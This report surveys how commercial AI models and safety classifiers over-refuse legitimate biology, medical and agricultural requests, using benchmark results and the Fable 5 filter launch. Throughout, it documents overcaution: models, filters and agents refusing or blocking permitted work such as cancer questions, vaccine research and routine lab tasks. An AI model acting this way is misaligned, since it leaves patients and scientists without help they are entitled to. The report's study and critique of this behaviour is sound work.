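GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about three in ten of these requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol about one in ninety, so advanced vocabulary evidently does not have to lead to a refusal. But OpenAI describes Astra's result as a slight regression that came with substantially safer behaviour on dangerous requests. SecureBio's tests with safeguards on also showed a drop, from 99% of benign requests allowed by GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.3% by Astra. SecureBio counts "soft" refusals, responses that do not substantively answer the question, so its figures reflect some of the bland overviews that a count of blocked messages would miss.

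Wrong flags can also affect a specialist's whole account. OpenAI may escalate accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. Repeated attempts to get practical biological help that crosses its policy boundary may trigger this escalation, and a scientist who rewords a legitimate question several times after a block could produce a similar pattern. Depending on the case, OpenAI may tighten the account's filters, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the user. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

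## Refusals of legitimate biology research in benchmark tests

The companies' published error rates come from test sets they wrote themselves. In 2026 three outside groups wrote their own biology requests, sent them to commercial AI models and counted the refusals. Some models refused almost no legitimate work and others refused most of it, but the groups sent very different requests and disagreed about what is legitimate.

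| | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Applied Scientific Intelligence | LatchBio and American Wetware | SecureBio |
| Material | 141 protein-design prompts | 107 tasks for AI agents | 542 questions from across biology |
| Systems tested | 19 models | 10 models in 16 configurations | 52 models |
| Period | Tested in May 2026 | Published in July 2026 | Tested from April to July 2026 |
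| Refusals of work the builders called legitimate | 0% to 91.5% | 7% to 74% | About 0% to 23.7% |

The benchmarks' builders have different interests. All five RefusalBench researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they present the benchmark as a guide for people choosing a model to run automated protein design. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, on using the leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration". SecureBio, which works mainly on preventing misuse, funded BioTIER with money from the philanthropic funders Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving and from several AI firms. It reports that none of them influenced the design or the analysis.

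The two groups with practical reasons to dislike refusals found many, and the biosecurity organisation found few. Their requests differ enough to explain this even if nobody skewed the results, but the pattern is a good reason to look closely at how each group labelled its requests.

### Matched protein-design prompts

RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues, contains 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe one task, such as designing a binder (a protein that attaches to a chosen target), and differ only in the target. The benign version uses a human protein. The borderline and dual-use versions use either toxins or proteins from more dangerous organisms, according to the rules described earlier. Because the task stays nearly the same, the comparison shows how much the target alone affects the response. Each model received each prompt five times, and a panel of other AI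 models classified the answers.

A strict refusal is an answer that declines or deflects the task. The models strictly refused 20.0% of benign prompts, 33.6% of borderline prompts and 41.8% of dual-use prompts. They hedged or only partly helped with roughly another 18% of the benign prompts.

Hardly any of the 19 models refused benign prompts at a rate close to the 20% average. Thirteen refused 6% or less. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. The other three Claude models each refused about a third.

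The Claude models' refusal rates varied widely by task, even when the target was an ordinary human protein. They refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of those to design an enzyme. They refused every benign request to make a protein more stable, although only three sets covered that task. Someone developing an enzyme therapy for an inherited disease would therefore have been refused far more often than someone predicting the same enzyme's structure.

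Weidener and colleagues suspect that a filter, rather than the models' own judgement, caused the Claude refusals. The panel attributed 99.8% of them to safety policy. The researchers also reran some of the prompts with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a software developer gives a model. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models in this check changed by less than seven percentage points. When the system prompt included a statement that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of the benign prompts, compared with 41.7% without it. The cause of this increase is unclear, and each condition had only 60 responses.

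### Youden's J

A high refusal rate can come from a model that recognises danger or from one that refuses nearly everything. To tell them apart, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a measure borrowed from medical testing:

J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

A model's J score is 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both at the same rate, whatever that rate is. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts, but its J is only 0.038 because it refused benign prompts at almost the same rate.

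The measure is most revealing for three successive versions of Claude Opus.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use prompts refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered. Of these, 21 were benign, and no prompt moved in the other direction. Weidener and colleagues call this a calibration regression, not a safety improvement. The regression is clear, at least for protein design. It is harder to say whether safety improved, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not show a gain. The test also included no disguised requests, some of which a stricter filter might catch.

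J also gives equal weight to both kinds of error, which few developers do. The model with the highest J in the panel, 0.787, refused 3.0% of benign prompts and 81.7% of dual-use ones. Opus 4.5 has a lower J but answered no dual-use prompts. Opus 4.5 is the better choice for anyone who thinks answering a dual-use prompt is more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a benign one. A developer worried about catastrophe would use a much larger ratio.

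### Agent tasks from published research

BioSecBench-Refusal tests agents, which work through a job in several steps. Wintermute and colleagues had 14 specialists write 61 routine tasks, each based on a published study, and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Most tasks come with data files that the agent has to open and analyse. The researchers ran ten models, six of them in two harnesses (the software that lets a model read files and run code), for a total of 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

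The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of routine attempts, with the Claude Opus models refusing most. Provider-side filters caused most refusals. For GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of routine attempts, and the model itself declined another 4%. The true rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted runs that produced nothing usable as not blocked, and about a tenth of all runs yielded no verdict.

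A block disrupts more work when an AI agent is running an analysis than it does in a chat. If a filter stops the agent at the ninth of ten steps, the biologist may lose the whole analysis. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. Refusal rates for the concealed hazards ranged from 1% to 62%. The gap grew as the biosafety level of the work rose from BSL-1 to BSL-3. The test's design produced part of this gap. Specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid words that would alert a filter, while many routine tasks contain such words because real papers do, so a filter that relies mainly on wording was bound to do badly.

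Wintermute and colleagues also found that configurations that often refused one kind of task tended to refuse the other, with a correlation of 0.91. They take this as a sign that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would also appear if some providers were stricter than others about all biology. The GPT-5.5 figures are more persuasive, because the filter blocked ten times as many routine attempts as the model declined after looking at the work.

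The researchers expect safeguards to shift from screening words to using agents that reason about the underlying biology. They tested this approach by asking agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. Some agents detected a few more of the concealed hazards, but in one configuration GPT-5.5 itself now rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. A model asked to look for hazards will also find more of them in legitimate work, so reasoning alone may not reduce over-refusal.

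### Short questions on both sides of the boundary

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, each of which had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three sets, each with a recommendation about who should get an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
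| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow group of the highest-risk topics | No general user |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Dual-use research with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology and safe questions on sensitive subjects | Everyone |

In one of the Related Biology prompts, a user asks how to distinguish antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. In another, a scientist asks why an experiment keeps failing to recover any DNA. Sixty of the 144 prompts are harmless questions deliberately written to come close to the boundary, on subjects such as epidemiology, disease surveillance and the history of bioweapons programmes.

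Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology set. The two lowest rates were 76.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 78.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and several other Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. Refusal rates on the two restricted sets varied far more, from 5.6% to 96.4%. The models that refused most of the restricted prompts also tended to have the highest refusal rates on permitted ones.

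Marshall and colleagues attribute most of the over-refusal to questions near the boundary. They list the prompts that each model refused in at least seven of ten attempts.

| | Near-boundary questions refused (of 60) | Other permitted questions refused (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 (38%) | 10 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 (35%) | 7 (8%) |

The errors are about three to four times as common near the boundary as on plainly ordinary questions. Each model refused three of the six questions on biosafety and biosecurity, the subject laboratory staff most need to know well. But refusing one in 12, or one in eight, of the ordinary questions is not trivial. Sonnet 4.6 refused some ordinary questions on structural biology and stem cells, for example. The figures for any single subject are rough because each had only six questions.

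### One model, four different results

Four of these tests included GPT-5.5, counting OpenAI's own test of benign biology requests, and their results barely resemble one another.

| Tester | What GPT-5.5 received | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | Short permitted questions | About 2% or less |
| OpenAI | Low-risk requests involving advanced biology, with no filters running | 8.3% |
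| Wintermute and colleagues | Routine agent tasks from published studies | About 44% |
| Weidener and colleagues | Protein-design requests with human targets | 57.9% |

The test dates can't explain the gap between the top and bottom rows, because both groups tested GPT-5.5 in May 2026. The type of request probably explains most of it. BioTIER's permitted questions are mostly short and conceptual, and only six of the 144 concern protein engineering. Every RefusalBench prompt concerns protein design, and many require a working plan. The routine agent tasks also involve practical work, often on subjects such as virology and toxins. A student's experience with GPT-5.5 would therefore be closer to the top row, and a protein engineer's closer to the bottom row.

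How testers access a model may also affect its refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's permitted questions, an even larger gap than GPT-5.5's. Weidener and colleagues accessed most non-Anthropic models through intermediary services, which can add filters or change settings. It is unknown whether this happened with Kimi, but 91.5% may not be a good estimate of the refusal rate Moonshot's direct customers would see.

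Test dates do matter for other comparisons. On July 2, Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested in May. With the same prompts and grading, three of the models' refusal rates on restricted prompts had changed by between 12 and 28 percentage points. SecureBio now keeps a public refusal tracker that shows how often each model refuses restricted prompts and answers permitted ones. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, scores change from day to day, a sign that companies keep adjusting the filters around a model. A published refusal rate therefore applies to a service on the day it was tested, and can be out of date before the company releases a new model.

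### When a refusal counts as correct

BioSecBench and RefusalBench contain nearly the same request but treat a refusal of it in opposite ways. BioSecBench's routine tasks include designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms, so an agent that refuses has refused legitimate research. RefusalBench's request, mentioned earlier, involves a bacterial toxin, and refusing it raises a model's J.

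RefusalBench assigns tiers by the target, not by what the new protein would do, so a model can earn credit for refusing to help with an antidote. The bacterial toxin prompt also describes its target as a select agent. A filter could earn a high J score by reacting to that label alone, and few scientists would include it in their own prompts.

Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only independent experts could establish whether the refusals of borderline and dual-use prompts were warranted. They also describe the dual-use prompts as keeping a legitimate research context, so it is strange that models get credit for refusing them.

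The paper includes a cleaner comparison, based on 15 separate control prompts whose stated aim is to make something more harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose. Refusal rates on these ranged from about 1% to 100%. The public leaderboard from Weidener and colleagues calculates J with the control prompts instead of the dual-use tier, which changes some models' scores greatly. One model's score rises from 0.064 with the dual-use tier to 0.889 with the control prompts, the difference between barely distinguishing dangerous requests and doing so very well.

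The change doesn't affect the scores of Opus 4.5 (0.671) and Opus 4.7 (0.234), because both models refused all the control and dual-use prompts. The decline between them comes entirely from prompts about human proteins, whose labels are the least controversial in the benchmark. This decline is probably RefusalBench's most reliable finding about over-refusal. The benchmark's ranking of models is less reliable because it depends heavily on a doubtful label.

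BioSecBench has a different weakness. Wintermute and colleagues, who built it, write that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that an ideal agent might refuse some of them. They treat the routine refusal rate as a measure of strictness, which each developer may set differently, so the 74% at the top of their range is not an error rate.

When a benchmark takes its methods from published papers, an agent that refuses a routine task is stricter about information than the journals that printed them. But an agent also does some of the work, so an AI company has to decide whether to carry out the analysis for someone it may know nothing about, while a journal editor decides only whether to let readers see the method. A company could therefore reasonably refuse some routine tasks even though their methods are fit to publish.

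BioTIER's middle set, Biomedical DURC, contains requests that working scientists make, including some for help with laboratory safety documents. SecureBio wants verified scientists to get answers to these requests, but the benchmark tests models as an ordinary member of the public would use them, so it counts every refusal in this set as correct. Refusing such a request from a virologist without special access therefore raises a model's safety score. A 98% answer rate on permitted questions is good news for students, doctors and most biologists, but it shows little about how often the model refuses specialists whose daily work falls in the middle set.

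### Reducing over-refusal without losing much safety

Over-refusal can fall quickly when a developer works to reduce it. In OpenAI's tests of advanced but low-risk biology, described earlier, wrongful refusals fell from 30.4% for GPT-5.4 to 8.3% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had added training data for GPT-5.6 to fix weaknesses in both refusing hazardous requests and answering legitimate ones.

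The improvement came with a small drop in safety, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety scores for the most severe biological requests and for dual-use requests each fell by 1.5 percentage points. If these rates applied to the day of traffic in the first hypothetical example, with 9,900 permitted requests and 100 restricted ones, GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 713 more useful answers than GPT-5.5 and one or two more unsafe ones. The real numbers would differ because OpenAI's test prompts are not a sample of ordinary traffic.

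These scores do not account for the filters, which might catch the extra unsafe answers but could also block some of the extra useful ones. The filters do not appear to have undone the improvement, at least on short questions, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% in SecureBio's test of the finished product.

One of the four models that Marshall and colleagues tested twice refused 28 percentage points more of the restricted prompts in July than in May, while its score on permitted questions changed by no more than about two points. None of its refusals in May came from a provider-side filter, but nearly all of its July refusals did, so the provider had evidently put a new filter in front of the same model.

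This is good evidence that a filter can target restricted topics without blocking general biology, but much weaker evidence about its effect on professional research. Some of the additional refusals may have been in the Biomedical DURC set, and BioTIER would count those purely as improvements even if the people asking were vaccine researchers. A test made of routine agent tasks, run before and after the change, would have better measured how much the change hindered them.

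### Open safety classifiers on routine biology

Outsiders can't test Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers separately from the rest of their systems, but several companies publish safety classifiers that anyone can download. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a test of six of these downloadable classifiers on 40 routine tasks and 33 hazardous ones from BioSecBench-Refusal. None classified more than 58% of the 73 tasks correctly.

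Meta's Llama Guard 4 refused 22 of the 40 routine tasks. Three others each refused between 11 and 14. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, produces a score and lets the user choose the cut-off. At its strictest setting it refused more than half of the routine tasks, and it rated the routine tasks, on average, as more dangerous than the hazardous ones.

The tasks that most classifiers refused tended to name a well-known disease. Five of the six classifiers refused a malaria project that would spread a gene through mosquitoes, and five refused a study of how a meningitis virus binds to its target. Four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the classifiers react to the names, which appear in their training data alongside outbreaks and deaths.

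The categories the classifiers assigned support this suspicion. One classifier labelled the malaria project "Sexual Content", and Llama Guard labelled the Ebola test "Code Interpreter Abuse". Llama Guard also applied its category for indiscriminate weapons to work on Ebola and mpox vaccines. A developer who saw only the verdict might assume that the classifier had found a real biological concern.

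A written policy didn't solve the problem. LatchBio gave two of the classifiers a rule that defensive biology is safe if it provides no meaningful uplift towards a weapon. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, still refused the malaria project. In its written reasoning, it recognised the defensive purpose but concluded that a specific engineering design would provide meaningful uplift. Neither the rule nor OpenAI's published policy specifies how much uplift is meaningful. gpt-oss-safeguard typically wrote about 320 words of reasoning when it got a routine task wrong and about 200 when it got one right.

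These results do not apply directly to the large companies' products. Most of the six classifiers look for many kinds of harm and have no special training in biology. LatchBio also had to paste long genetic sequences into the text, which made one classifier produce gibberish. The closest link is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor, which the company describes as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard but specially trained. The test matters more to small companies and universities that run an open model and rely on a free classifier. They could easily block their own vaccine research while believing they had added a sensible precaution.

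### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests are no longer their makers' latest. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since the tests of GPT-5.5. Anthropic has followed the Opus 4 models with Opus 5 and the Fable series, and xAI has followed Grok 4.20 and 4.3 with Grok 4.6. The older results still show which kinds of work filters tend to block, but they are a poor guide to choosing a model in December 2026.

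The few newer results vary less than the older ones. In November the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that a new model, Beam, scored 97.2% on BioTIER's permitted questions, compared with 97.7% to 100% for the other models tested. The set has 144 questions, so the gap between Beam and the next model is less than one question. GPT-6 Astra's score of 95.3%, mentioned earlier, is somewhat lower. BioTIER's permitted set is now very easy for most models, so it can reveal a serious problem but little about smaller differences.

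Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals come from the model itself, not from a filter. LatchBio found that on virus-engineering tasks the model would help to neutralise or deactivate a virus but not to redesign one. Filters that react to disease names can't distinguish between purposes in this way. The safeguards did not lower Grok 4.6's scores on LatchBio's other benchmarks, which measure whether a model can do biology. A filter that blocked much ordinary work would have lowered those scores.

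None of the three benchmark papers covers a Fable model, so none measures the broad biology filters that Anthropic introduced in June 2026. Anyone who tests those filters will have to decide how to count a fallback to Opus. Under SecureBio's method, the same filter decision on the same question could count as a success in the Claude apps, where Opus will often answer, and as a refusal through Anthropic's API, which has no fallback by default.

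## Effects on medicine, public health and agriculture

Claude Fable 5 launched with a biology filter that covered more of everyday medicine than any Anthropic had used before. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August 2026, and the weeks before that change provide some of the best evidence of how a broad biosecurity filter affects questions from patients and doctors.

### The June 2026 launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, its safeguards sent biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all subjects, and that an answer from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal.

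Complaints followed within a day. A report in The Register by Claburn (2026), *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes Mike Famulare of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus at the start of nearly every session, including one that contained only the word "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for laboratory management software unrelated to research.

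Famulare's greeting contained no biology, so something else about the session or account probably triggered the filter, but it is hard to say what. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, but Famulare reported that Claude Code had read no files. Famulare also called the switch silent, although Anthropic had promised to tell users about it. A likely reason is that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, which anyone reading only the answers could miss, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

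These complaints show that the filter caught plainly harmless requests, but not how often, because people rarely post about a question that worked. Anthropic did not immediately give The Register a refusal rate, but a spokesperson acknowledged that evening that the safeguards were too strict and said the company was working to reduce false positives in biological research. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" was about limits on AI research that it had at first hidden from users, not the biology filter.

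Anthropic defended the filter on grounds of danger and timing. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and it cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably run active biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also had no narrower classifier ready, and waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers with no interest in biology. The danger justifies a filter on advanced research, but only the timing explains why the filter also caught questions about surviving cancer.

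The timing argument is fairly strong. A biologist whose question the filter blocked on Fable 5 still got Opus 4.8, the model they would have had if the launch had been delayed. In the Claude apps, the filter therefore mostly withheld an improvement rather than removing something biologists already had. Its drawbacks were interruptions, unfinished answers and, in some software, error messages in place of answers.

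| Date in 2026 | Event | Biology requests to Fable |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | Most go to Opus 4.8 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends the model because of US export controls | No access |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | Broad filter still in place |
| August 6 | Anthropic updates the biology classifier | Everyday health and education mostly open, dual-use research goes to Opus 5 |
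| September | Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 | Life-science research and development still goes to Opus |
| November 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 | Strong biology safeguards remain, biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos |

The suspension followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and was unrelated to biology. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had made the safety margin much larger than for any earlier launch and had expected this to frustrate users.

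### Ordinary health questions in the first four days

Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), a team at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, tested the filter before the suspension. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, they typed 500 questions into Fable 5 between June 9 and 12, each in a new chat. The questions came from HealthSearchQA, a public set of 3,173 health queries of the kind people type into a search engine. Two reviewers recorded whether a notice of the switch appeared before any answer, and a third settled the 26 cases where they disagreed.

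Fable 5 sent 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%, 95% confidence interval 44.2% to 53.0%) to Opus. A safety notice interrupted Fable 5 partway through answering another 21. It answered the remaining 236 (47.2%) in full.

| Subject | Sent to Opus | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 74.7% to 95.6% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 | 79.3% | 61.6% to 90.2% |
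| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68.0% | 54.2% to 79.2% |
| Other or general | 95 of 223 | 42.6% | 36.3% to 49.2% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 6 of 19 | 31.6% | 15.4% to 54.0% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26.3% | 11.8% to 48.8% |

Most of these groups are too small to rank the subjects reliably, but cancer's place near the top is surprising because few diseases have less to do with biological weapons. The most likely cause is vocabulary. The filter caught 27 of the 30 questions that contained the word "cancer", 21 of the 22 with "survive" and all ten with "spread", so Unutmaz's complaint was largely accurate.

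The filter's catch rate also varied by type of question. It caught 63.1% of questions about how serious a condition is or how it will turn out, and 49.6% of those asking what something is, but only one of the 55 about diagnosis or treatment. Fable 5 explained how to tell whether a breast lump is cancerous, but sent Opus a question about how common breast cancer is in men. Adiniaev and colleagues caution that the study can't separate the effect of a question's purpose from that of its wording, because questions about treatment seldom name the disease. They also entered each question only once. Fable 5 answered whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips and sent the same question about low blood pressure to Opus, but a second attempt might have produced a different result.

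The researchers took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, so their sample had too many about prognosis. When they reweighted the results to match the full set, the rate barely changed, staying between 47.5% and 48.8%. Their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 5%, because Anthropic's figure covers whole sessions on every subject.

The study's largest gap is that nobody recorded how Opus responded to the 243 questions. A smaller and much weaker test suggests that Opus would have answered most of them. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which names no author, reports giving Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions. Opus answered all of them, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43, including eight of 15 in college medicine, 11 of 15 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology. One of the blocked high-school questions was about natural selection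 in giraffes.

The filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The write-up emphasizes this gap, but the result for college medicine is more useful because it roughly matches the Boston figure. The test also ran through Claude Code's command line, where a blocked question produced an error citing Anthropic's usage policy, so users received a refusal from the provider instead of being switched to Opus for an answer.

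The same filter affected independent evaluators. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. When Opus answered in Fable's place, testers had to search the logs to find out which model they were grading.

### Refusals over medical advice

A chatbot may also decline a health question because its developer doesn't want it to act as a doctor, or because the model has low confidence in its answer. Those refusals are unrelated to weapons, so loosening a biosecurity filter won't reduce them.

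The Boston team's comparison suggests that the two problems overlap little. The team gave the same 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95 of them (19%). Fable 5 had sent only 25 of those 95 to Opus. Gemini declined a smaller share of the questions that Fable 5 sent to Opus (10.3%) than of those it kept (27.2%). The study doesn't establish why Gemini declined. Caution about medical advice and a different biosecurity filter are both plausible explanations, but the two models were clearly not reacting to the same features.

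Other medical tests report refusals that are very unlikely to involve biosecurity. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, three models each received 8,460 prompts about dental X-rays. GPT-5.4 gave no recommendation for 227 of them (2.7%), which the researchers attributed to ambiguous images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave one. The same Gemini model had declined about a fifth of typed health questions, and it answered every X-ray prompt possibly because the test required a fixed format. Adiniaev and colleagues also cite a test of 250 neurosurgery exam questions with images, in which one model declined 102 and another attempted them all.

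How a hospital can resolve a refusal depends on why the model refused. Permission to use a model without its biology filter would not help a dentist if the model refused to read an X-ray because the image was unclear. A low error rate can also mislead. In a study of medical misinformation that the Boston team cites, one model never accepted a false claim because it refused nearly everything.

### What the August update changed

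Anthropic deployed the retrained classifier in its own products on August 6. Fable could then answer questions about laboratory results, symptoms, coursework and clinical care, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. The new version came later to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so a hospital using Fable through one of them could have had the old filter for some time after the announcement.

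After the update, a family doctor should rarely trigger the filter, but a virologist still will. Some work is harder to classify. A poisons specialist advising on an overdose is doing both clinical work, which Anthropic wants to allow, and toxicology, which it restricts. The same problem arises for an infectious-disease physician when a patient's virus stops responding to a drug. Anthropic's published text does not make clear whether such work is allowed or restricted. The checks also cover uploaded files, so a harmless question about a patient could trigger them if the attached notes include a long virology report.

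Anthropic reported an 85% cut in fallbacks but not the starting rate. If the Boston figure of 48.6% fell by 85%, about 7% of those health questions would still go to Opus. That assumes the cut applies evenly, which nobody has shown and which is almost certainly false. A virologist who asks only restricted questions might have seen hardly any change, while a patient asking about blood tests might have stopped seeing fallbacks altogether. The Boston team lists repeating its test on the later version as future work.

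Anthropic has also described the 85% reduction in different ways. In August it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks across its products. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medical questions. If all biology fallbacks fell by 85%, then at least 85% of the original fallbacks concerned material that Anthropic is now content to let through, assuming the new classifier misses little of what the company still means to restrict. The narrower September wording is safer to rely on, but it doesn't support that conclusion because it leaves restricted requests out of the count. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported a cut of about 85% in "blocked questions", which is broader than either.

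Neither version measures effects on anyone's health or research. If Opus answered a patient's question in July and Fable answered it in September, the change counts as an improvement in the fallback rate, even if both answers were correct and led to the same visit to the doctor.

The boundary for professionals has hardly changed since then. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that queries about life sciences research and development would still go to Opus, a wider description than the three fields it named in August. Anthropic also kept strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.2. As of September, the company listed biology among the categories where its filters produce the fewest false positives, but it gave no rate.

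### Switched, blocked, delayed or lost

The Boston study measured switches and interrupted answers, while the exam test measured outright blocks. How much a user loses in a switch depends on how much better Fable is than Opus at the task, and Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of that difference.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which AI agents carry out scientific research tasks, Anthropic measured the following scores.

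| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24.7% |
| Opus 5 | 29.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% |

The standard error on each score is about four percentage points, so Fable 5 and Opus 5 are too close to distinguish. At least on this test, scientists whose requests the filter sent from Fable 5 to Opus 5 in August lost no measurable performance. By September, the same switch meant giving up a model that scored 24 points higher. The gap grew because the model behind the filter had improved, not because Anthropic had made the filter stricter. Opus 5 is still the fallback for biology under Fable 5.2.

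The comparison is only rough, since the benchmark covers many sciences and Opus 5 completed the biology tasks that Fable's own filter caught. Evidence specific to biology supports the same conclusion. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 (Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted) to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. Anthropic did not report how Opus 5 did on those targets, so the results are better evidence of what the restricted model can do than of what researchers lose without it.

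For someone asking about a symptom, the loss from a switch is probably small. An answer that stops halfway is worse, because the reader may see an alarming statement without the qualification that would have followed. Adiniaev and colleagues consider this the more worrying of the two failures, though it affected only 21 of their 500 questions and they did not track what readers did next.

Delay is harder to estimate, and none of these studies timed it. When the Claude apps switch a conversation to Opus, it stays there until the user changes it back, and the original question can then trigger the filter again. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses and the user has to decide what to do. Each of these takes a minute or two, or longer if an automated analysis has stopped overnight. Delay would matter most in an outbreak, when public health staff are under pressure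 and ask many questions about one named pathogen. The launch filter caught about two-thirds of the infectious-disease questions in the Boston sample, but those questions came from the public, not an outbreak team.

Wrongly blocked requests also cost some biologists a small amount of money. When the biology classifier blocks a request before Fable produces any output, Anthropic still charges usage-based customers for the request, and also for Opus's answer if they have automatic switching on. It doesn't charge for the equivalent block in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the biology charge helps to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

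Lost research is the most serious possible harm, but it has the least evidence behind it. Famulare's report documents a tool that did not work properly, but it does not show that a disease model went unbuilt as a result. A scientist blocked by one filter can try another company's model, ask a colleague or read the original paper, and some who do will lose very little. Others may drop an idea, which a count of refusals would not show. Dias and colleagues could not isolate such an effect of the select agent laws even with years of publications to compare, and Fable 5 has been public for only about six months.

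### Crops and livestock

The evidence on agriculture is much thinner. Neither test of Fable 5 measured questions about plant disease, veterinary medicine or farm animals separately. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* relays a second-hand complaint that the filter flagged work on RNA-sequencing data from sheep. The article also gives the fallback rate as 0.05% of queries, whereas Anthropic's launch post said under 5% of sessions. At most, the complaint suggests that the filter also affected work outside human medicine.

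The benchmarks described earlier provide little information about refusals in agricultural research. Every benign prompt in RefusalBench uses a human protein, so the results don't show how often models refuse to help someone improve a wheat enzyme. Its dual-use tier draws on the list of select agents, which includes pathogens of crops and livestock, but it averages any results for those pathogens with all the others.

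In Anthropic's crop protection exercise, graders thought that Mythos 5 had saved biologists weeks of work. Those biologists had the version without the biology filter. A plant pathologist who brought the same problem to Fable would very probably be switched to Opus, since the work is life-science research. However, the exercise compared Mythos 5 with having no AI, so Opus might still save much of that time.

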